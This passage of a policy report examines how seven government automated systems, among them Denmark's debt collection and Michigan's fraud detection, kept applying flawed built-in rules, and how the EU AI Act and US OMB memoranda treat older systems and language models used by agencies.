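The replacement, PSRM (Public Sector Revenue Management), is an American product for tax authorities. In September 2016 parliament's finance committee approved a budget of 1.1 billion kroner, and the ministry expected to finish by the end of 2018. The team responsible for PSRM also had to prepare simpler laws, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Udvikling af det nye inddrivelsessystem og tilslutning af fordringshavere* (2019).

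About 800 public creditors had to join one by one and agree which types of debt they would send. The broadcaster DR had four types, while the tax authority's system for business taxes had 171. Each type can need detailed rules. *Uberettiget modtaget seniorpræmie*, a document from Gældsstyrelsen, the agency that now collects public debts, covers a single type in 15 pages, the repayment of a bonus for older workers by people who claimed it knowing they were not entitled to it. It includes filters for the debts that creditors send, and the agency has to keep the filters up to date.

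This reverses one of EFI's embedded values. EFI accepted doubtful debts and left debtors to discover any mistakes, whereas PSRM requires creditors to correct their data before collection starts. This requirement delayed the move to PSRM. By August 2019 only 47 creditors had joined, some only partly, and PSRM could not yet support the seizure of property. Total public debt had reached 118 billion kroner by the end of 2018.

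The developers finished the new system, PSRM, in 2021, 0.9 percent over a budget of 1.29 billion kroner, according to a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament. But in 2020 PSRM held 12 billion of the 135 billion kroner that people and businesses owed. The rest stayed in DMI, the part of the old system that stores debts. Municipalities lost access to DMI on 31 December 2025, according to slides by KOMBIT, their joint IT organisation. The tax authority's own system for business debts will not start sending new debts to PSRM until 2026 or 2027.

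### Millions of debts that nobody could vouch for

Replacing the software did not correct the debt records. In August 2015 the ministry sorted 20.5 million debts by how likely they were to be enforceable. It could not determine whether 7.5 million of them, with a face value of 34.3 billion kroner, were enforceable, but it estimated an 81 percent probability that they were. If that percentage applied to the number of debts, about 1.4 million of them were unenforceable, but nobody knew which ones.

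Checking all these debts by hand would have made little financial sense. Almost 88 percent had an estimated market value of 2,000 kroner or less each, and together these made up only a fifth of the total face value. The agency concentrated on larger debts. In 2019 its staff checked about 400,000 debts and cleared 325,000 for collection, according to Gældsstyrelsen's *Oprydning* (2019). The cleared debts were worth 4.1 billion kroner, an average of about 12,600 each.

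EFI caused only some of the errors. According to an answer from Skatteministeriet, the minister later acknowledged that large parts of the debts contained faulty data, in addition to the lapse problems EFI had caused.

Holding a debt back protects the debtor from unlawful collection but can also prevent them from clearing it. After complaints from the public, the ombudsman investigated how the agency advises people who cannot pay off their debts because of data errors or legal doubt (Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Gældsstyrelsens vejledning om muligheder for at afhjælpe udfordringer forbundet med uafklaret gæld* (2025)). Some people paid anyway so they could prove they were free of debt. In November 2026 the government said it expected to repay about 26 million kroner to people and businesses that may have paid invalid debts, according to B.T.'s *Millioner skal tilbagebetales efter mangeårig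 usikkerhed om gæld* (2026). It will cancel and refund debts of up to 5,000 kroner without checking each one, and staff will review the larger ones during 2027.

The largest clean-up began in June 2026, when the government decided to write off about 6.3 million small, faulty debts over two years. B.T.'s *Staten dropper at indkræve små gældsposter for 775 millioner* (2026) reports that these debts are mostly interest and fees, worth 775 million kroner in total, or 123 kroner each on average. About 2.4 million faulty debts will remain. These figures are not directly comparable with the 7.5 million counted in 2015, because that count left out separate interest debts.

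In October 2026 people and businesses still owed 164 billion kroner, although 454,000 fewer people were in debt than in 2023 (B.T.'s *Knap en halv million færre har gæld til det offentlige* (2026)). The shutdown does not explain the whole amount, because in June 2015 the ministry already thought that 51.9 billion of the 71.9 billion kroner then outstanding could not be collected.

### Changing the law to suit the computer

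Parliament also dealt with the faulty dates by changing the law. Under a political agreement described by Skatteministeriet, debts in DMI will not lapse before 2030, which the ministry calls the last postponement. The agency therefore no longer needs to know whether a debt would otherwise have lapsed in 2019 or 2024, but it still has to find debts like Mette's, which had already lapsed before Parliament postponed the deadline.

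The postponement has a reasonable purpose, since without it many people would have escaped their debts because the state's software failed, while those who had paid on time got nothing. But it also puts the burden of that failure on debtors. Someone whose debt would have lapsed in 2019 can remain liable for another 11 years, and may be unable to settle it during that time. The write-off of small debts shares the burden more fairly, because the state gives up money it might have been owed. Australia declared its old wage calculations lawful, but neither Danish measure does this for past collections.

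Since 2018, Danish ministries drafting a bill have also had to consider whether authorities can administer it digitally, and the policy favours simple rules and objective criteria that a computer can apply. EFI's problems are a good argument for this policy. The law on lapsed debts had suspensions, extra periods and separate treatment for interest, and neither the software nor the staff handled them reliably. Simple rules are also easier for debtors to check. If parliament chooses the cut-off, a programmer does not have to invent one later, which answers part of Citron's objection to rules made in code. Australia's agencies might have noticed the effect of changing "must" to "may" if someone had been required to ask how the software would implement the change.

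Lawmakers could remove a protection because it is hard to program. For example, they could have made EFI's payment plans lawful by abolishing people's right to comment first, but people would then have lost a chance to point out that their recorded income was wrong. A fair test is whether parliament would want the new rule even if the computer could handle the old one. A single lapse date for a debt and its interest might pass this test, but the postponement to 2030 would not, since nobody would have needed it if the records had been sound.

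People who write a rule for a computer may still fail to foresee its effects. British ministers wrote Universal Credit's monthly assessment with automation in mind but overlooked that wages are sometimes paid early. A ministry can reduce this risk by testing a draft rule on real cases before parliament votes. Denmark's debt records would have been a poor test because so many of their dates were wrong.

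## What the seven systems have in common and where they differ

Each of the seven systems kept applying a choice made when it was built, even after people had good reason to change that choice. The systems differ widely in what the choice was and who exposed it.

| System | What the builders fixed | Value it carried | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment insurance | Silence counts as fraud | Catching fraud matters more than avoiding false accusations | Appeal judges, claimants, state auditors |
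| Universal Credit | Wages count in the month they arrive | Simple automatic awards matter more than steady income | Four working mothers in court |
| Australian job seeker penalties | Benefit stops once an official rejects the excuse | Certain punishment matters more than individual judgement | Outside lawyers advising the department |
| Australian welfare calculation | The old system's results are the test for the new one | Continuity matters more than a fresh reading of the law | A senator and a tribunal |
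| British immigration casework | Rules for linking records, and no number shared with other bodies | Processing cases matters more than following people | Inspectors, auditors, The Guardian |
| Dutch tax on savings | Tax on an assumed return, with no figures on real ones | Easy collection matters more than taxing real income | Taxpayers in the Supreme Court |
| Danish debt collection | One lapse date per debt, and no block on lapsed debts | Collecting matters more than checking that the debt still exists | The government's own lawyers |

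The next table measures time from the first clear warning with a known date. For the Australian welfare calculation, the table tracks the unlawful spreading of wages, because the new engine was abandoned before it replaced the old one.

| System | First warning | Time to stop | Time to change | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | April 2014 | 15 months | Nearly 3 years | Over 3 years for refunds, almost 10 for damages |
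| Universal Credit | 2018 | No separate halt | About 2 years, for monthly wages only | Some cases still in a tribunal after 5 years |
| Job seeker penalties | September 2023 | 10 months | Unfinished after 3 years | 604 of 964 people paid after about 2 years |
| Welfare calculation | October 2020 | 3 years | 2 months, through an unrelated reform | Limited compensation after about 5 years |
| Immigration casework | March 2024 | Unknown | No shared number planned | 13,000 of about 46,000 records by May 2024 |
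| Dutch tax | December 2021 | About a year, for most savers | At least 7 years | Unfinished after almost 5 years |
| Danish debt collection | September 2015 | Same day | 6 years for the software, over 11 to connect every creditor | Unfinished after 11 years |

The table is more useful for comparing the three parts of correction within one system than for judging which country acted fastest, because a lawsuit, a legal opinion and a newspaper story give an agency different degrees of certainty. Denmark stopped on the day its lawyers reported but is still repairing the damage. Michigan only had to deactivate one function, but according to Government Technology, its officials should have known about the data problem more than a year earlier. Stopping mostly takes someone willing to order it. Repair also takes usable records, which an agency may lack if its software has overwritten dates.

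### Six ways a choice persists

**A missing decision step.** The Australian penalty software is the clearest case, because it gave officials no way to use the discretion that parliament had created. MiDAS could not assess intent. When Michigan finished reviewing its fraud findings in August 2017, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported that in most of the reversed cases the person had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud. Denmark's system omitted the step in which debtors could comment. The Dutch tax is an exception because the law itself left officials nothing to decide.

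**A fixed unit of time.** Universal Credit, Centrelink and Michigan all had trouble because employers pay or report wages over one period and the benefit runs on another. This problem was larger in Michigan than accounts of its automatic fraud findings suggest. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 72 percent of the reversals in cases where staff had played some part involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. Some mismatch is unavoidable, and counting wages when they are received only moves the errors to other people. Mismatched periods have little to do with the problems in the Dutch tax or the British immigration records.

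Wrongly linked records are rare among the seven systems but unusually hard to undo. Only the British immigration system provides strong evidence of them. In a milder Danish case, a bankrupt company could still appear as the debtor, which Gældsstyrelsen (2019) gives as an example of the faults its staff look for.

Some of the systems default against the person. Michigan's system treated a failure to respond as fraud, the Dutch tax office still assumes a return on assets unless the taxpayer proves a lower one, and Denmark's EFI left debtors to find its mistakes. But defaults can also favour the public. Universal Credit assumes zero earnings when no pay data arrive, Denmark's new system puts the burden of bad data on creditors, and the Dutch default now costs the state money.

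Denmark had the worst problem with unreliable old data, and Michigan, Centrelink and the Home Office had some of the same trouble. DWP could correct future Universal Credit awards without first cleaning up decades of records, because the system's pay data arrive daily. The Dutch problem is different because the tax office never collected the figures it now needs.

**Dependence on one supplier** mainly made it expensive to replace a whole system in these cases, and seldom kept a particular rule in force. The Home Office had to extend a contract on poor terms, and Michigan has moved from one supplier's product to another's. But Michigan could switch off its automatic findings while still using FAST's software, and Denmark dropped KMD's system altogether. DWP and DEWR were slow even though they controlled their own software. Contract disputes that never became public could change this conclusion.

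### Whether the software was the cause

The same delays might have happened without computers. Officials may have wanted the outcome or managed badly, or rules on paper may last just as long as rules in software.

Ng (2025) argues in *Technology and Public Law* that scandals like Michigan's required "deliberate choices" by politicians and civil servants to buy and use faulty technology. Michigan fits this view well, because the state asked for decisions made without staff and its consultant encouraged more findings of fraud. Dutch governments also kept the assumed return partly for the revenue. The Australian penalties are much harder to explain this way, because DEWR had asked for a more flexible law and the unlawful cancellations withheld only about $1.4 million in benefits over 27 months.

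Even in Michigan, intentions don't explain everything. The completed review covered 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The better-known 93 percent, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an earlier, partial review. The 85 percent amounts to about 34,200 cases, which better explains the often-quoted 34,000 victims than the partial results from that May do.

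If the computer's findings had been wrong only as often as the investigators', about 16,500 fewer would have been wrong, though the two groups of cases may have differed. The investigators' 44 percent error rate is also serious. They followed the same logic trees as the computer, so much of the harm probably came from the policy and would have occurred even if a person had made every final decision.

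Of the seven systems, Denmark's gives the strongest grounds for blaming management. Rigsrevisionen's *Report on the financial management of the Ministry of Taxation* (2015) found that SKAT had managed its activities and resources unsatisfactorily throughout 2011–2014. Property assessments, which had nothing to do with EFI, had also gone wrong. Staff did not know the relevant rules well enough, and nobody could produce minutes of the quarterly meetings between the top managers of the ministry and SKAT. The auditors traced some failures to software that did not adequately provide for due process, and others to management decisions or a lack of resources.

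Better management did not undo the damage. Denmark finished the replacement software within 1 percent of its budget but still has millions of faulty debts. By 2024 only 4 percent of creditors were not yet fully connected to it, but these included the tax authority's own system, which accounts for about a third of all public debt. Rigsrevisionen called this unsatisfactory. Poor management does not easily explain the fault in Universal Credit either. Its early software was a costly failure, but the later system coped with a surge of claims in the pandemic and still double-counted wages.

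Centrelink's practice of spreading wages, which dates from at least 1991 and had its own written guide, is the strongest evidence that habits can last as long as code. The job seeker penalties are also some evidence of this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the software left officials no room to consider whether to cancel a benefit, and also that the officials themselves never considered it. If DEWR had used paper forms and told its staff just as little, they would probably have cancelled the same benefits. The software would have mattered more if an official had read the new law and tried to use it.

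It is difficult to imagine the British identities being merged in a paper system. A clerk can put a document in the wrong folder, but cannot combine tens of thousands of people's files by changing one rule. Someone who corrects a date on paper also usually leaves the old one legible, whereas EFI replaced it.

A proper test would compare two agencies that applied the same rule, one on paper and one in software, and then tried to change it. None of the seven systems offers anything close to that comparison, so they support only a modest causal claim. Officials or lawmakers usually supplied the value, often without thinking about it, and the software then applied it to everyone. Software had its greatest effect on later attempts to correct mistakes, because the design of the records limited what anyone could fix.

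### What automation offers in return

Human decisions have serious faults of their own. Ng notes that in some American mass adjudication systems, one official may grant 3 percent of claims and another 88 percent. Immigration researchers call this "refugee roulette". Delays also do harm. In 2017, Americans waited more than 605 days on average for a Social Security hearing, and 10,000 people died while waiting. With a computer that applies one rule to everybody, the result no longer depends on which official decides the claim, though the rule may be bad.

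A consistent error is also easier to correct in bulk, which mattered a great deal in Michigan. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the state's fraud penalties, about 7 percent. Judges upheld the agency in just 8 percent of the fraud appeals that state auditors examined (FOX 17), and the agency's own review also reversed about 70 percent of the penalties that nobody had appealed. If the state had waited for people to appeal, roughly 44,000 unfounded penalties would have stayed in place.

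The agency could carry out this review because it had a list of everyone it had penalised for fraud. DEWR could also identify the 964 people whose benefits its software had cancelled. Centrelink has a record of every debt, but the record doesn't show which debts were calculated by spreading wages. To correct decisions in bulk, a system therefore has to store the method used for each decision as well as the result. Builders can easily leave the method out because nobody needs it to make the payment.

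### Three quick fixes in Australia

Correcting the main fault was slow in all seven systems, counting from the first warning to the last repayment. The best-documented quick changes were smaller and were made to the same software that DEWR struggled for years to bring into line with the law.

| Error in the penalty software | When staff found it | When DEWR released a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | April 2020 by technical staff, July 2023 by programme staff | August and September 2023 |
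| Wrong penalties caused by that fix | February 2024 | April 2024 |
| Moved people into the Penalty Zone before their assessment was finished | May 2024 | 26 June 2024 |

The Ombudsman's timeline also helps reconcile the two accounts of when DEWR discovered the largest error. Technical staff identified a fault in the code in 2020, but the staff who check the programme did not notice until three years later that people were receiving wrong penalties. The fixes then took about two months, so most of the delay seems to have come before staff recognised that the fault was harming people.

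The last error in the table is the best comparison. DEWR corrected it within two months. By then it had known for more than half a year that the automatic cancellations might be unlawful. Everyone agreed that the assessment should come first, the software already held the information it needed, and no official had to make an extra decision. DEWR also controlled the code and did not have to persuade another agency. Restoring the discretion, by contrast, required legal advice, new work for Services Australia and better notes about people's lives.

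The Dutch government's first patch worked for similar reasons, because it needed only figures that tax returns already contained.

These fixes were quick only after the right people had noticed the problem, and the assessment error had existed since 2018. The release dates also give no information about repayment. Fixes can realistically be this quick when everyone agrees on the rule and no new facts are needed, but few of the main faults in the seven systems meet those conditions.

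### Treating procurement as policymaking

Several of these choices were made in a contract or technical specification, where the public had no say. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that American law encourages this. Procurement rules are meant to secure things like a good price and fair bidding, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. The duty to consult the public on new rules does not cover contracts. An agency can therefore set policy through a purchase without having to justify that policy.

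Mulligan and Bamberger propose treating a design choice as policy if it limits officials' future discretion or turns a general standard into a number. American courts already do this in other settings. One regulation required "appropriate" fences for dangerous animals, and an internal agriculture department memo set the height at eight feet. A federal court rejected the number because the department had adopted it with so little process. Courts have also told agencies to give reasons for preferring false alarms to missed dangers, or the reverse. Mulligan and Bamberger write mainly about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following written rules, but their test works at least as well for Michigan's logic trees. Michigan's rule that ten days of silence proved intent turned a general standard into a number, much as the fence memo did.

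Public consultation might have helped in Michigan. Lawyers for claimants could have objected before the launch, and the agency would have had to explain why it treated a failure to reply as proof of fraud. But it had ignored the same objection from its own former director, so a duty to listen might not have been enough unless a court enforced it. In Britain, the monthly rule did go through Parliament, yet nobody seems to have raised the problem of early paydays. A review of purchases would not have covered the Australian penalties, because DEWR bought nothing when the law changed in 2022.

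Mulligan and Bamberger also recommend "contestable design", in which software shows staff the value judgements built into it and lets them question a result while they work, instead of leaving disputes to a later appeal. They cite research on radiologists who used software to read breast scans. The radiologists carefully checked the scans marked as suspicious but rarely looked again at those marked as normal, so they missed nearly all the cancers the software had missed. Human review alone is therefore a weak safeguard. A button for reporting that a file contained two people could have helped a British immigration official. But contestable design would not have helped with Michigan's automatic findings unless the state had first put an official back into the process.

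*Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024), a concept paper from Georgetown University, pays more attention to what happens after the purchase. It proposes that agencies plan for a system's whole life, including its replacement. Before building anything, an agency would define what counts as failure, and the new team would work with the people who maintain the old system. Bidders would have to explain how their automated components work and guarantee the access needed to maintain them. Contracts would include a plan for handing the work to someone else, and agencies would share their experience of each supplier.

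The two proposals are somewhat at odds, even though Bamberger also signed the Georgetown paper. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to deliberate more before committing themselves. Cohen and colleagues warn that fixed requirements can themselves preserve bad technology. In their example, an official framework required the team updating the software for GPS satellites to use an outdated method of moving data. The method was too slow, and the satellites launched without the update. Cohen and colleagues would let teams depart from such requirements if they document why.

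Defining failure in advance is probably the most useful of their ideas for these seven systems. Michigan could have agreed to suspend automatic findings if judges overturned more than, say, a third of them. Services Australia could have set a minimum speed for its new calculation engine and tested the engine against it before spending $191 million. A handover plan might have strengthened the Home Office's position when its competition for a new Atlas contract collapsed. Disclosure by bidders would have helped less, because the agencies wrote or approved most of the harmful rules.

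No trial has shown how well either proposal works. Cohen and colleagues developed theirs in workshops with academics and officials, and deliberately left questions of cost for later. Mulligan and Bamberger relied on central teams of government technologists for expertise, and 18F, one of their two model teams, no longer exists. Someone also needs to have a duty to act when a system meets the definition of failure. DEWR's draft legal advice was clearer than most statistical thresholds would be, but the department still took months to act.

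## How new AI rules treat systems already installed

Better purchasing rules come too late for software an agency already runs, so lawmakers who regulate AI have to decide what happens to older systems. The European Union's AI Act exempts most of them until someone redesigns them, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2030. The White House told federal agencies to bring their riskier AI up to standard within a year or stop using it, but left most changes to existing contracts until renewal.

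Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American rules would have covered the main fault in any of the seven systems. Britain and Australia are outside both. The American rules bind only federal agencies, and Michigan's system belongs to a state. Denmark and the Netherlands are in the EU, but their systems applied rules written by people, and the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out such rules. The American definition of AI excludes it too. A harsh rule in ordinary code can therefore get less scrutiny than a mild one in a machine-learning model. The boundary is less clear in the EU, where a 2026 annex lists expert systems, which reason from rules that specialists supply, as a type of AI.

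### Benefits and migration under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for a larger group of "high-risk" uses. Under Annex III, this group includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In migration, it includes lie detectors, assessments of the risk that a traveller poses, and tools that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits. Software that only does a narrow or preparatory task can be excluded from the group, unless it profiles people.

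The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, document the design, and make sure the system keeps logs and people can oversee it. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

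### Article 111 step by step

Article 111 of the Act determines when an older system has to comply. With the dates from the European Union's official text of the amendments, an agency can work through it like this:

1. **Does the Act ban the practice?** If so, the age of the system makes no difference. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025.
2. **Is the AI part of one of the EU's large border and migration databases?** These include the Visa Information System and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. If the AI was in service before 2 August 2027, it must comply by 31 December 2030.
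3. **Was any other high-risk system on the market or in service before the requirements started?** For benefits and migration, the cut-off is 2 December 2027. A newer system must comply from its first day.
4. **Has its design changed significantly since the cut-off?** If so, it must comply from then on.
5. **Is it intended for public authorities?** If so, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes it. Otherwise there is no deadline.

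The amendments delayed the cut-off by 16 months but kept the 2030 deadline. More systems now count as old, and each has less time to comply.

The legislators left the dates for the databases as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives them. On a literal reading, a component that enters service in October 2027 is too late for the special rule but early enough for the general one, so it must comply by August 2030. Oddly, one that enters service earlier, in July 2027, has five months longer to comply.

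The amendments also clarify that the cut-off applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If one agency started using a product before December 2027, the supplier can keep selling the same design, and a public authority that buys it in 2029 still has until August 2030 to comply.

### The same benefits model with and without an upgrade

Suppose that on 1 November 2027 an agency starts using a model that recommends whether to grant a housing benefit. It handles 5,000 claims a month.

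| Situation | Requirements apply from | Claims handled between the cut-off and that date |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody redesigns the model | 2 August 2030 | 160,000 |
| The supplier significantly redesigns it on 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 | 15,000 |
| The agency waits and installs it on 1 February 2028, as the first buyer | 1 February 2028 | None |

It may be hard to tell whether an upgrade is significant. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". This is a change that gives the system a new purpose, or one that affects compliance and that the supplier did not plan for in its first formal assessment. But a system from before the cut-off may never have had such an assessment, in which case the agency has nothing to compare the upgrade with. If staff raise the score a claimant needs from 60 to 70, many people could lose the benefit even though the system's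 design arguably stays the same.

### Whether the rule rewards leaving a system alone

Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives agencies some legal reason to leave installed systems unchanged. If staff discover in 2028 that a model underrates people with irregular wages, correcting it thoroughly could make the full requirements apply more than two years earlier than if they left it alone. Agencies already have other reasons to avoid changing fragile software, as Deloitte's advice on the Australian penalty system showed. Article 111 also gives them a reason to rush a launch before December 2027.

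A public authority that plans to keep its model gains only a delay by leaving it unchanged, because the model must meet the requirements by August 2030 anyway. An authority that plans to replace the model before then avoids the cost of making it comply. Private companies have the strongest incentive to leave their systems unchanged, since those systems then never have to comply. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply, so an agency cannot use Article 111 to defend a model that breaks them.

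The legislators' reasons in the 2024 preamble include legal certainty, time to adapt and the continued use of existing systems. They justified the deadline for public authorities by citing those authorities' public accountability. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added that technical standards and national supervisors were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. They said the changes would help "without reducing the level of protection", but if an unassessed model handles a claimant's case in 2028, that claimant has less protection than under the original dates.

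Some kind of grace period makes sense because benefit payments could stop if every model without the right paperwork had to shut down on the same day. This reason does not apply to copies that agencies buy after the cut-off, because nobody depends on them yet. Legislators could also have let agencies correct harmful errors without losing the grace period, although suppliers might then have presented ordinary upgrades as corrections.

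The grace period could also make past decisions harder to repair. Until 2030, an older model does not have to keep the logs that the Act requires, so the agency in the example might have no record of how the model reached some of the 160,000 recommendations. Centrelink had this problem with its debts.

One of the 2026 changes should help agencies find errors sooner. It lets organisations that use AI, not only suppliers of high-risk systems, process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to check for bias. The legislators give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and may exclude some groups. An agency could check an old model this way long before it has to comply with the rest of the Act.

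### The American memoranda

The US rules relevant here are in three memoranda to federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls OMB's AI memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into procedures.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB)'s *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers new and existing AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it decides on federal benefits, detects benefit fraud or assesses the risk of foreigners who want to enter or stay. Agencies must test such AI, assess its effects, monitor it and,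 where appropriate, offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements.

An agency has two ways to avoid that outcome. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and an agency could easily argue this about an old system that pays millions of people. The officer must confirm the waiver every year and normally publish a summary of the reasons. The agency can also decide that the AI is not a principal basis for its decisions. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not need the extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If this refers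 to the high-impact category, it is a narrow reading, because M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact use.

The second memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025 and to older contracts that they extend after that date. If an agency signed a one-year contract in June 2025 with an option to extend it each year, the rules would apply from the first extension in June 2026, even if the software had not changed. An agency can delay the rules with a longer contract. If it had signed for a fixed five years, they would not apply until it bought again in 2030.

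The third is the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04. It carries out President Trump's order on "Preventing Woke AI" and applies to large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. These must follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking** means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty.
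- **Ideological neutrality** means that it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

| | M-25-21, on use | M-25-22, on buying | M-26-04, on unbiased AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Keep enough rights to government data and improvements to it | No training of commercial AI on non-public government data without consent | No rule |
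| Portability | Prefer products that work with others | Contract terms on moving data and models | No rule |
| Supplier dependence | Consider terms against lock-in | Terms such as handing over knowledge, rights to code made under the contract and clear prices | No rule on switching, but suppliers must disclose basic information |
| Values | Civil rights, privacy, human oversight | Same risk rules as M-25-21 for high-impact AI | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
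| Older systems | Comply by 3 April 2026 | Comply when the contract is extended | Change contracts where practicable, at the latest before an extension |

All three memoranda appear to be in force in December 2026. The US government's contact point entered M-25-22 in the OECD's register of AI policies in May 2026, and M-26-04 builds on both of the earlier memoranda. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon, in a memo of 20 October, called compliance with the White House's directives on unbiased AI mandatory. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

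M-26-04 openly sets policy through purchasing, but its two principles, truthfulness and political neutrality, do not address the values that caused trouble in the seven systems. A model can meet both principles and still treat an unanswered letter as a sign of fraud. The agency also decides for itself whether the memorandum applies to a model that only scores claims.

### Criticism and the government's replies

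Hickok (2026) argues that M-26-04 lets suppliers evaluate themselves and puts too little scrutiny on existing contracts. The wording supports this. Agencies must ask for a supplier's usage policy and summary documents, but they can choose whether to ask for test results or the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Until agencies want to extend an old contract, they have to change it only "to the extent practicable."

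A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, addresses part of the criticism. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and gives the government the right to run its own automated tests and to suspend a language model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contracting officers still decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts. An earlier memo (GSA, 2026) shows that GSA already generally left this decision to them when it changed its purchasing rules.

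Companies and civil liberties groups both objected to drafts of the clause, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer accurately. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed this as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody knows exactly what this means and that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose content they dislike. A GSA spokesperson replied that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had used the feedback to clarify definitions and suppliers' obligations. This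 does not answer McSherry's objection, because the clause still does not define "unsolicited ideological content".

### What a purchaser can inspect, change and leave

On paper, American agencies can inspect more than purchasers under the AI Act can. Under M-25-22, an agency that runs its own evaluation must use test data it has defined itself, and the supplier should not have access to that data. This would catch a model that does well only on familiar examples. If an agency cannot see the code or the model, M-25-21 directs it to send in test cases and study the answers. The AI Act relies more on the supplier's documents and the system's logs, which a purchaser of an older system may not get before 2030.

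European and American rules both allow agencies to change a system. A European agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes over the supplier's duties. The original supplier must then give the agency the necessary information and technical access, and the 2026 amendments add fines for suppliers who do not. American agencies can negotiate rights to the code, but the supplier of a commercial model may change the model for all customers at once. Under GSA's clause, the supplier has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards, so an agency could use the altered model for a week without knowing it had changed.

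M-25-22 does the most to help an agency leave a supplier. It calls for data and models to be portable from the start, and for a plan to transfer them when the contract ends. The AI Act does not regulate these contract terms, so a European agency has to negotiate them itself.

The AI Act is binding law, and regulators can investigate and impose fines once its requirements apply. OMB states that its memorandum M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit because of an untested model cannot rely on the memorandum in court. The next administration can also withdraw it. M-25-21 replaced a year-old Biden administration memorandum, so a five-year contract could easily outlast the rules an agency signed it under.

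## Correcting values in AI systems that governments depend on

An agency that replaces coded rules with a language model can no longer find all of its decision logic in one program. The values behind a decision may come from six places, and different people control each of them.

| Where the value sits | What it could settle | Who can change it | How fast | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
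| Training | How readily the model accepts an excuse | Developer | Under an hour for a small experiment, much longer for a release | Only the model's behaviour |
| Developer's statement of how the model should act | Whether caution outweighs helpfulness | Developer | A day to rewrite, but the model changes only after retraining | The text, if the developer publishes it |
| Instructions | Which excuses count | Agency, and any supplier that adds its own | Minutes, plus testing | Usually nothing without a formal request |
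| Connected data | Whether the model receives a record of an illness | Agency and the bodies that keep the records | Months or years | A claimant's own file |
| Tests | Which mistakes count as failures | Agency or supplier | Days or weeks | The results, if the agency publishes them |
| Contract | Who may change the model or go back to an old version | Agency and supplier together | At renewal, unless both agree sooner | Parts of the text |

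The times are rough and assume that everyone agrees on the change.

Nevada's unemployment appeals involve several of these places at once. According to Ho, Martin and colleagues' *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025), a law review article, the state agreed to pay Google $1 million for a tool to help decide them. The tool analyses hearing transcripts and evidence, draws on unemployment law and prior cases, and recommends whether to grant the benefit. If earlier referees tended to disbelieve a certain kind of witness, the tool could repeat that habit even though nobody wrote it into an instruction. The state ran dozens of tests before signing, and planned to have a committee check the tool weekly while Google adjusted it and quarterly after launch. The committee can object to a bad recommendation, but Google controls how the underlying model is trained.

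### The missing discretion with a language model

Australia's penalty software kept cancelling benefits after parliament changed "must" to "may". Suppose the employment department, DEWR, had used a language model instead. The model would read an official's notes of the interview with the job seeker and follow this instruction: "If the person has no reasonable excuse, cancel the payment." After the amendment, someone would change the instruction to: "If the person has no reasonable excuse, consider their circumstances and decide whether cancelling the payment is appropriate."

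Changing the model's instruction takes a minute, and a lawyer can read the new version. Such a reading might have exposed the misunderstanding between DEWR's lawyers and its policy staff. But if nobody had thought to open the file, the model would probably have gone on cancelling benefits under the old instruction.

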